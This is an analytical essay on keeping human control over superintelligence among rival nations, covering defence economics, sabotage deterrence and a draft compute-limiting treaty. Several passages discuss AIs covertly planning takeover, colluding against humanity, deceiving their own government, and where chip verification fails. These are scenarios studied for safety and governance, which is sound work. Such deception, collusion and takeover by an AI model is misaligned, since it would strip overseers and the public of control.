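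Buterin argues that an AI in a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack might partly fail, though he doesn't promise that people would win easily. The risk of failure may deter an AI with a lot to lose, but it is less likely to deter a doomsday cult or an AI that expects its developer to shut it down soon.

He also expects cybersecurity to favour defence in the end, because developers can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws before releasing a program. He cites a decline in errors per thousand lines of code, based on an AI-generated survey, and admits that most experts are less optimistic. Against manipulation, he proposes giving everyone a loyal AI adviser only slightly less capable than the persuader, though nobody knows whether such an adviser would be good enough.

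Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that protecting potential victims is better when possible, but notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. He thinks the most powerful AIs at any time have to be aligned, even if some weaker ones are not.

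The two disagree less than they seem to, at least about a world where someone has a controlled superintelligence. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly superintelligence could quickly prepare countermeasures against any particular attack. In his scenario nobody has one, and the systems that people rely on to build their defences are planning the takeover. Other commenters made the same point. This objection doesn't apply to the argument for a singleton, which starts from an actor whose superintelligence obeys.

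AI researchers disagree about how far behind a defender can be. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs would lose if they were six months behind, and he expects careful companies to fall more than three months behind because alignment takes time. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied in a comment that a six-month lag seems fine, because a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

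If the controlled superintelligence comes first, its owners have time to repair software and install air filters before a rival exists. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that a lead widens if growth accelerates. His worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that multiplies effective compute a hundredfold, because whoever finds it first may be able to take over. If an uncontrolled rival found it, the defender could quickly lose its lead.

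A head start protects people only if somebody uses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before it became a problem. Defenders may also face several rivals at once. Lukas Finnveden argued that misaligned superintelligences might join forces against humanity and divide the gains, while Davidson thought that one of them might betray the others if humans made it a good offer.

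### What happens when both sides spend more

Superintelligence would let both attackers and defenders invest far more effort. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, when the two sides increase their investment, this favours the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender once investment is high enough.

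A simple model shows how this can happen in cybersecurity. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and a side that invests effort x finds each one with probability 1 − e^(−x). If both sides invest x, the attacker can expect to find 20(1 − e^(−x))e^(−x) flaws that the defender has missed. This number is 1.7 when x is 0.1, reaches a maximum of 5 when x is about 0.7, and falls to 0.13 when x is 5. By then the defender has repaired nearly every flaw, so even an attacker with unlimited resources could expect to find only 0.13.

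The defender loses this advantage if new code keeps adding flaws faster than the defender can fix them, or if a cleverer attacker finds kinds of flaws that the defender doesn't know to look for. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that their result may apply to uses of AI that "in essence scale up existing capabilities", which would not include a superintelligence inventing a completely new weapon.

History offers only limited reassurance. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies seldom shift the balance between offense and defense much, citing the lack of a clear long-run trend in rates of death in conflict. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* agrees that the lack of a trend is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance.

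The difficulty of defence is probably connected to the number of deaths in war. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But deaths can also fall as defence becomes harder, if weapons become so destructive that nobody dares to use them.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears of a drastic shift in that balance to predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran out. People adapt when a problem gets worse gradually, but they can't adapt to an attack that ends human control the first time it succeeds.

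### How large a lead would be enough

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the balance with contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. In one common version, the chance that an attack succeeds is

p = (kA)^m / ((kA)^m + D^m)

where A is what the attacker spends and D is what the defender spends. The attacker's advantage is k, so if k is 10, each dollar of attack counts for as much as ten dollars of defence. The number m says how strongly spending decides the result. When m is low, the weaker side wins more often by luck.

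The table shows how much defenders must spend, as a multiple of the attacker's spending, to keep their chance of losing control to at most 10 per cent. It covers a single attack and 100 independent attacks of the same size.

| Attacker's advantage (k) | One attack, m = 1 | One attack, m = 2 | 100 attacks, m = 1 | 100 attacks, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 949 | 31 |
| 10 | 90 | 30 | about 9,500 | 308 |
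| 100 | 900 | 300 | about 95,000 | about 3,100 |

The required lead grows in proportion to the attacker's advantage. If controlled actors held 99 per cent of all resources and spent everything on defence, they could withstand one attack by a rival with a tenfold advantage, at either value of m, but not one by a rival with a hundredfold advantage.

In practice they would devote much less to defence. If they used a tenth of their resources for defence and the rival put everything into attack, they would have only 9.9 times the rival's resources. That is enough to stop one attack if neither side has an advantage, but not if the attacker has a tenfold advantage.

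Stopping repeated attacks can help a defender as much as a huge increase in spending. A defender that always found and disabled the attacker after one failed attempt would need about a hundredth of the lead it would otherwise need if m is 1, and a tenth if m is 2. An obedient superintelligence might be very good at finding and disabling attackers, but the benefit is smaller if there are many of them, because each gets a first attempt.

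The formula doesn't apply to a recipe for ruin. If a weapon costs a fixed amount and no defence works against it, a larger budget won't protect the defender once someone uses it. The defender can only find the weapon first or deny people the means to make it.

### When prevention would be unnecessary

People could stay in control without preventing uncontrolled rivals worldwide if they spent enough on defence to withstand every kind of attack that could end human control, from all the rivals likely to try it. They would also need to detect attacks in time, or have defences that work without warning. These defences would have to be sufficient even against the kind of attack that is hardest to defend against, which is probably biological, according to current assessments.

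The risk would also have to keep falling. If people had a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control each year, they would have only about a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a thousand years. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 per cent but halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be about 1.5 per cent. Defence can therefore replace prevention permanently even if it is imperfect at first, provided it improves fast enough.

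A balance that met this standard could still be unpleasant to live with. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they spend heavily on arms and the wars that do break out are large. People might similarly keep control of their AIs only by spending a large part of their wealth on defence.

Nobody can currently show that defenders would meet the standard. Any list of possible attacks includes only the ones people have thought of, and a superintelligence would probably think of others. An obedient superintelligence could search for them too, but it would have to find and block all the decisive ones, whereas a rival would need only one that works.

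If defences weren't ready when the first rivals could appear, governments could restrict dangerous systems for the years it takes to install air filters and secure software and to set up fast vaccine production. They would need permanent restrictions, as premise 4 claims they do, only if some decisive form of attack stayed cheap, hard to detect and impossible to block even after obedient superintelligences had worked on defences for a long time.

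## Several nations, each with its own obedient superintelligence

Suppose the United States, China and perhaps a few other states each have a superintelligence that obeys them, and none can overrule the rest. Human control would last only if the balance between the nations held, each nation kept control of its own system while competing with the others, and together they stopped anyone else from running an uncontrolled one. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others. Two nations might deter each other for centuries while both hand more and more decisions to their systems. They might also control their own systems perfectly but fail to notice one that had escaped from a private laboratory.

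Human control could survive a collapse of the balance of power. If one nation conquered the rest, it would still command its superintelligence, and the world would have a singleton. The greater danger to control is what nations might do, or stop doing, because they fear being conquered.

### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that know roughly who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely outcome. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. Or they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both sides prefer to war.

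Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Today they are evenly matched, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war. But one is growing faster, and in two years the other will have only a 5 per cent chance of winning. Both would do better than war if the faster state promised the slower one 45 for good and kept 55. But in two years the slower state would expect 5 − 10 = −5 from war and would have to accept almost anything, so the faster state could take the 45 back. Nobody can force the faster state to keep its promise, so the slower state has a reason to fight now.

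The slower state would wait if it could get enough before the balance shifted. Let p₀ be its chance of winning now, p₁ its chance later and c its losses from war, with everything measured as a share of the prize. Let b be the value of what the faster state hands over now and can't take back. Fighting now is worth p₀ − c. Waiting is worth b plus what the slower state could still get by threatening war later, which is p₁ − c, or nothing if that is negative. In the example, it fights unless b is at least 0.4. If p₁ is larger than c, c cancels out and the slower state fights whenever p₀ − p₁ > b.

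Powell (2006) traced the commitment problems that Fearon describes to the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Slow shifts are less dangerous because a rising state can offset each one with a small concession. Superintelligence might cause a faster shift than any in history. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's reasons for war, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets a superintelligence.

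If several states already had obedient systems of similar strength, none would have much reason to hurry. The commitment problem would return if one of them started to gain a lead over the others.

### Whether one nation could outgrow the others

When two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers why AI might change this. Its author, Tom Davidson, argues that AI and robots would let a country turn output into more labour, which then produces more output, so growth could speed up as an economy gets bigger. He models a country's output as

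Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

The table applies this formula to two economies that start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, with k set so that the larger one initially grows at 6 per cent a year.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Its doubling time at that growth rate |
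|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 12 years |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 4.6 years |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 14 months |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 6 weeks |

Most of the change comes late and fast, which makes the commitment problem worse. The formula reaches infinity soon after the last row, so real growth would have to slow down. If it slowed while output still took years to double, the larger economy would end up with a clear majority rather than nearly everything. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in weeks.

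Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as a single bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind. Forethought considers this possible. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

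No country can make advanced chips alone, so a country that cut off trade would see its output fall sharply. But if output doubled every few weeks, the country would soon recover from even a threefold fall, and its government might accept that loss in return for lasting dominance.

Davidson finds another objection more convincing: followers can copy what the leader had to discover. The leader's companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. American systems might show workers in German factories how to build robots, which would then build more robots there. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its companies from selling AI abroad in this way. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group seized power in the leading country, or if an American-led bloc tried to outgrow authoritarian states.

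A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected much less copying, because once AIs do all the research, no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could get in. The commenter thought even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow all the others unless they attacked it or cut off its trade.

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might later split. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Forethought doubts that this risk would deter a bloc with a strong shared ideology, or a single country whose government can stop its regions from breaking away.

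A country could also pull ahead by expanding into space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's resources would dominate economically. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 90 per cent of those resources or only about its proportional share.

A country could outgrow the rest without threatening anyone or breaking any international rule. Even if its leaders intended to leave other nations alone, those nations would still have to guess what a later government would want once the country produced 98 per cent of the world's output.

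### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift military power this much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, he argues that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however rich the attacker is. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In the earlier example, such weapons would make war so damaging to the faster state that it couldn't safely take back the 45 by force.

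To escape this, a superintelligence would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon considers both unlikely. An attack on a well-hidden arsenal would need thousands of steps to work the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or choose its moves at random. If missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country beforehand, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

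He intends the argument to cover superintelligence, except for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its weapons. He has no answer to that case, though he suspects nuclear weapons would then be a minor worry.

Fearon's case is stronger when both sides have a superintelligence, because the defender can use its own to look for weaknesses and repair them. It is weaker if one side improves so quickly that the other has no time to adapt. Deterrence also protects a state's territory better than its future influence. A nuclear state could be safe from invasion and still lose most of its influence if other nations settled the solar system without it, though it would keep control of its own superintelligence.

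Deterrence works only if leaders believe in it. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike was possible. He suggests that states could make attacks on their AI projects less likely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something, such as shared technology, in return for holding back. Threats of retaliation do little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace.

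### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a well-known proposal to keep the peace through the threat of sabotage. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published it in 2025. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

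The argument, as Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, begins with the claim that the first state to get a superintelligence will probably be able to dominate the world. Its rivals would therefore rather disrupt the project than let it finish. They would also want to disrupt it if they expected the project to lose control of its system, since that would threaten them too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think we are already approaching a situation in which no great power dares to try for a monopoly.

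The threat is against the AI project, not against cities. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, a rival could begin with covert operations to spoil a training run and go as far as physically attacking data centres. AI research that runs without people is a particular concern because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

For deterrence to work, each state has to see roughly how far its rivals have progressed and know what would make them act. Under the proposal, governments would therefore announce in advance how they would escalate and make their data centres more transparent. They would also build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

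MAIM addresses the commitment problem by giving the slower state an option less drastic than war. If sabotage can keep a rival from getting too far ahead, the slower state doesn't have to fight while it still can. A leading state that expects sabotage also has less reason to race.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Even with good intelligence, false alarms could be frequent. If two states each assess the other every month, and each assessment has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding that the rival has crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 70 per cent. Demanding stronger evidence before acting could reduce false alarms, but it would make states more likely to miss a real breakthrough.

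Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from this kind of uncertainty. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. Miles Brundage warns that a faster race leads developers to neglect safety and security, which could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. If Brundage is right, the race Kreps prefers would make both uncontrolled systems and war more likely.

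RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also criticised MAIM directly in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describing the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that they mistake self-defence for aggression. It argues that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively, and that a rival threatening to sabotage it is trying to preserve the balance of power.

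This is a fair reply when a state really is seeking total dominance. But the same data centre might serve hospitals, businesses and the army, and the government that owns it may deny that it wants to dominate. The reply also assumes that a superintelligence might get around nuclear deterrence, which Fearon thinks very unlikely. If he is right, a rival's project is much less threatening, and an attack on it is harder to justify.

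*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared subjugation, and it favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. Resilience undermines MAIM, though, because a state can't deter a project by threatening sabotage if the project is built to survive it.

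MAIM is also a plan mainly for the time before anyone has a superintelligence. A threat to disable data centres is less convincing once a superintelligence defends them. If the threat works, it prevents a monopoly, but the states still have to decide whether to stop development or continue it together.

### Dividing the future in advance

States that wanted to go ahead together could agree on how to share the power superintelligence brings. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that such agreements are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up research. Until then, no state knows whether it will win, which should make compromise more attractive.

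Suppose five equally matched states each have a 20 per cent chance of winning everything in a contest. If a state's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, a guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.447. The gamble is worth only 0.2 × √1 = 0.2, less than half as much. A state that valued every additional galaxy as highly as the last would value the two equally, and would prefer the guaranteed fifth only because a contest would use up resources.

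The deal can also survive some overconfidence, which private information tends to cause. Suppose two states can each have half, but each believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything. With square-root preferences, half is worth about 0.707 of the whole, which is more than a 60 per cent chance of everything, so both accept, whereas with linear preferences both refuse. Security, health and comfort have sharply diminishing returns, so most people should prefer the deal, but a government that wants to spread its ideals through as much of space as possible might not.

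The state that ends up ahead would still be tempted to break the agreement. In the earlier formula, the remedy is a larger b, meaning the others receive more in advance that the leader can't take back. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This would have a similar effect among those countries but would do little to reassure China.

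Forethought suggests that countries might use AI to make credible commitments never to break away from a bloc. For example, two governments could jointly build an AI system to guard both countries' data centres. They could both inspect its training at every stage and design it to refuse orders from either government alone.

However, an AI that holds two governments to an agreement has to disobey either one when it tries to break that agreement. If the governments can still direct, correct and stop the AI by acting together, humans control it, but neither government does alone. If nobody can change the AI, the commitment is stronger, but nobody controls the system. So the more fully AI solves the commitment problem, the more the participating states resemble a single authority on the matters the agreement covers.

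### Rival superintelligences that want people to stay

Competition might restrain superintelligences even if nobody controlled them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies to AI an economic argument about why powerful rulers sometimes take less than they could. It assumes that the superintelligences want resources, care nothing for people and are too strong for any government to punish. In the model, people produce a useful material, such as zinc, in territory one superintelligence dominates, but can move some production to a rival's territory.

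In each period, the local superintelligence can take everything and gain S, or it can skim off a smaller amount, T. If it ever takes everything, people leave, and it gets only s in every later period. It also has the option of paying for the zinc, but never does because theft is more profitable. It prefers skimming if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the discounted loss of future gains, and the right side is the immediate gain from taking everything. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 30, it skims whenever δ is at least 40/70, or about 0.57. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough.

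The same inequality applies when people have no rival to flee to, but for a different reason. People who have lost everything produce less, so a patient monopolist taxes them instead of taking everything. Even a superintelligence with only one opportunity to take anything may pay for zinc in advance if people refuse to produce more than they need for themselves. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted system and people who can neither punish it nor go elsewhere.

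The argument depends on people producing something that the superintelligence can't get as cheaply without them. If it could replace them with machines and then collect at least as much each year as it got by skimming, s would be at least as large as T, and the inequality would fail for every δ below 1. Thompson replies that a superintelligence would have better things to do and could leave mundane work to people. But this protects people only while their work is worth more than the land and energy they use, and cheap robots could eventually make it worth less.

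People in the model have also already lost control. They can leave one master for another, but they can't direct or stop either. The model is therefore evidence about how people might survive a loss of control, but it doesn't show that several nations could avoid one.

### Pressure to hand over decisions

People have some protection while their work is valuable. AI could make that work worthless while also pushing governments and companies to remove people from decisions. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, an influential 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this could happen. In one of its stories, companies automate more and more jobs, including management. The most automated companies grow fastest and increasingly trade with each other instead of with people. Together, the companies use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water,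 even though no single AI plans a takeover.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that societies have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to defend it, so it can't ignore them completely. If it could tax automated companies and rely on an automated army, it would have less reason to listen to citizens. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to regain power.

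An obedient superintelligence should make some of these failures easier to avoid. If the owners of Critch's companies could ask where the process was heading and order it to stop, they would be unlikely to let it continue until they died of thirst. Good advice helps less when every owner sees the danger but would lose too much by stopping alone. Rivalry likewise gives each nation a reason to give up controls that put it at a disadvantage. Two governments may agree that a person should approve every military strike, yet each may drop the requirement if it expects the other's system to act in milliseconds. Even if both systems obeyed their governments throughout, the two countries could end up in a war that no human had time to prevent.

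Governments could agree to keep the slower procedure. Each would have to check that the other side was following it, which is difficult when removing human approval takes only a software change.

Citizens can also lose power while a human remains in control, for example if a dictator commands an obedient superintelligence and an automated army. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore partly a warning about which humans will have control, as well as whether any will.

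### When one nation loses control

If competition made one nation careless enough to lose control, the others might contain its system. If a single global owner lost control, there would be no other owner to help. The table compares the two arrangements. It treats each owner's failures as independent and, where containment is possible, assumes that the other nations can stop one escaped system within a year but not two or more at once.

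| Arrangement | Yearly chance that each owner loses control | Chance that human control ends within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One global owner | 1% | 39% |
| Five nations, any failure is final | 1% | 92% |
| Five nations, one failure can be contained | 1% | 5% |
| Five nations, one failure can be contained | 5% | 68% |

Every additional owner makes the world more dangerous if nobody can contain a failure. But if the other nations can contain one nation's failure, five nations are much safer than a single, equally careful owner. In this model, competition could raise each nation's yearly risk of failure to about 3.3 per cent before the five became more dangerous than the single owner.

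Real failures might not be independent. All five nations might rely on the same flawed method of control, or one escaped system might infiltrate the others. Espionage could lower everybody's risk by spreading a good safety technique between nations, or raise it by spreading a subtly defective system.

Nuclear weapons also make containment harder, because an arsenal that protects a nation from conquest protects whatever is running in its data centres too. A government that knew it had lost control would probably ask for help, since it would be in danger first. But a government deceived by its superintelligence might insist that everything was fine and threaten to retaliate against anyone who interfered.

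### A cartel or a singleton

Nations that had superintelligence would share an interest in keeping it from cults, criminals and careless companies. Fearon thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in limiting the spread of AI-enabled weapons to terrorists, although the technology's many civilian uses would make limiting it extremely difficult. Each nation would have to police its own territory, and together they would have to deal with governments that couldn't or wouldn't police theirs.

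In Kreps and colleagues, Brundage describes pressures that such a group could apply, from ending chip exports and imposing sanctions to credibly threatening force in extreme cases. He wants these tied to safety standards that everyone knows in advance, and he distinguishes them from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes more likely when no such standards exist. He adds that the world should constantly watch for misuse of AI and make society more resilient, in case some actors stay outside any agreement.

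In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards, such as distinct hardware, to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies would join partly to keep their access to profitable markets. A cartel that also suppressed new superintelligences would be easier to sustain than one that relied on public spirit, because its members would profit from having fewer competitors, but that profit would also tempt them to call every newcomer dangerous.

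Whether such a group is a singleton depends on what happens when its members disagree. Suppose four of five members want to shut down a laboratory in the fifth, whose government says the laboratory is under control. If the four can force the laboratory to close, the group has the final say and can suppress threats to its authority, even from its own members. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if it could also control matters such as taxation and territory. If the fifth can refuse, no single agency has authority over all the members, even if together they have suppressed every newcomer for a century.

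A group whose members can refuse is therefore a real alternative to a singleton, and the word "only" in premise 4 is too strong unless every such group must fail, which none of the arguments above shows. They do suggest that the members would need to be secure against each other, compete without giving up control, and be able to contain a failure in one of their own countries. Such a group would also spread power less widely than "multipolar" suggests. If five governments permanently forbade the nearly 190 countries outside the group to build a superintelligence, those countries would see little difference from a single government doing so. A member's right to refuse, which keeps the group from being a singleton, could also prevent the others from stopping an uncontrolled system inside that member's borders.

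## How a treaty could check that nobody is training a superintelligence

When several nations have a superintelligence, each has to judge whether the others' systems are still under control, and a government may refuse to let outsiders look. A treaty that banned training a superintelligence would make that judgement unnecessary. Inspectors would instead have to find out whether anybody was using enough computer chips to train a dangerous system. If they could do this reliably, states might be able to prevent uncontrolled systems without forming a common government, and the word "only" in premise 4 would be wrong.

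Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Without verification, a state that kept the treaty might face a superintelligence that a rival had trained in secret.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a complete draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The draft has fifteen articles and gives specific numbers, which the team calls its best guesses. The team believes the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it straight away, but doesn't think the political will exists yet.

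### Why inspectors would count chips

Training a large model takes algorithms, data, skilled people and compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, install and power. The draft measures computing capacity in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip that draws 700 watts. A data centre with 10,000 of them needs about 10 megawatts and a cooling system to remove as much heat.

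Few firms can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens monitoring chips to the way chemical weapons inspectors monitor the ingredients of weapons, and calls the analogy strong.

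Compute is only an indirect measure of what the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors can, however, estimate the number of operations in a training run beforehand and check it afterwards.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, it prohibits further training above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over the code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

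These limits are low. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took more than forty times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because better algorithms will achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with three other proposals that have a numerical limit. One would prohibit runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two only runs above 10²⁷.

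The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Each country has 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities it has declared to the treaty's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on a task. A separate limit on the chips' total memory makes it harder to spread illegal training over many small clusters.

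Private owners could keep their chips under consolidation. A large data centre could stay where it is, under monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely. Each country would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, since somebody might repair them.

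### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose somebody keeps 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft allows outside declared facilities, and uses them for a prohibited training run. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit precision. The draft assumes 8-bit training that uses half of each chip's capacity, so the useful rate r is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The time t that N chips need to perform C operations is

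t = C / (N × r)

Sixteen chips perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. They take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table applies the formula to larger clusters and adds the draft's schedule for finding them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | When the draft expects to have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
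| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |

The schedule is demanding because authorities would have to find clusters of each size, up to 10,000 chips, at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited training run. The draft is also weak on the smallest clusters. The treaty text requires countries to register all clusters within 120 days, but under the schedule, the search for those with 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years.

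The two-year figure also applies only to a model trained from scratch. It takes less compute to download the weights of a powerful open model and train it further. Sixteen chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for this kind of training in 73 days.

How small a cluster inspectors must be able to find depends on how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. To finish training within a year, a hidden project would need about 32 chips for 10²⁴ FLOP, 320 for 10²⁵ and 32,000 for 10²⁷. Inspectors would therefore have to look for huge industrial sites if a superintelligence needs at least 10²⁷ FLOP, but for a few server racks if 10²⁴ is enough.

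### Following chips from the factory

The draft would have inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They would start where companies make the processors and memory, and follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty would normally forbid sales to countries outside it. Its governing council could also limit total production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

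Scher and colleagues think the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, though they note that China is developing its own. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips is feasible today. They add that even the worst case is manageable, because governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

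Knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily show where it is or what it is doing, and even a few per cent of a very large stock is a lot of computing power. If the million missing chips each performed like an H100 and worked together, they could reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about 117 days. They would be hard to hide in one place because they would need about a gigawatt of power. But a hidden data centre of 200,000 chips could be filled if just 1% of the stock went missing and ended up in the wrong hands.

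### Finding data centres from outside

Large data centres are easy to see. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a small building, but it usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which are unusual on a building that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less.

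The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use an earlier estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

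Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification do. They think investigators could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to conceal them, but could not completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state did try. Their figures come from public research, so intelligence agencies may do better.

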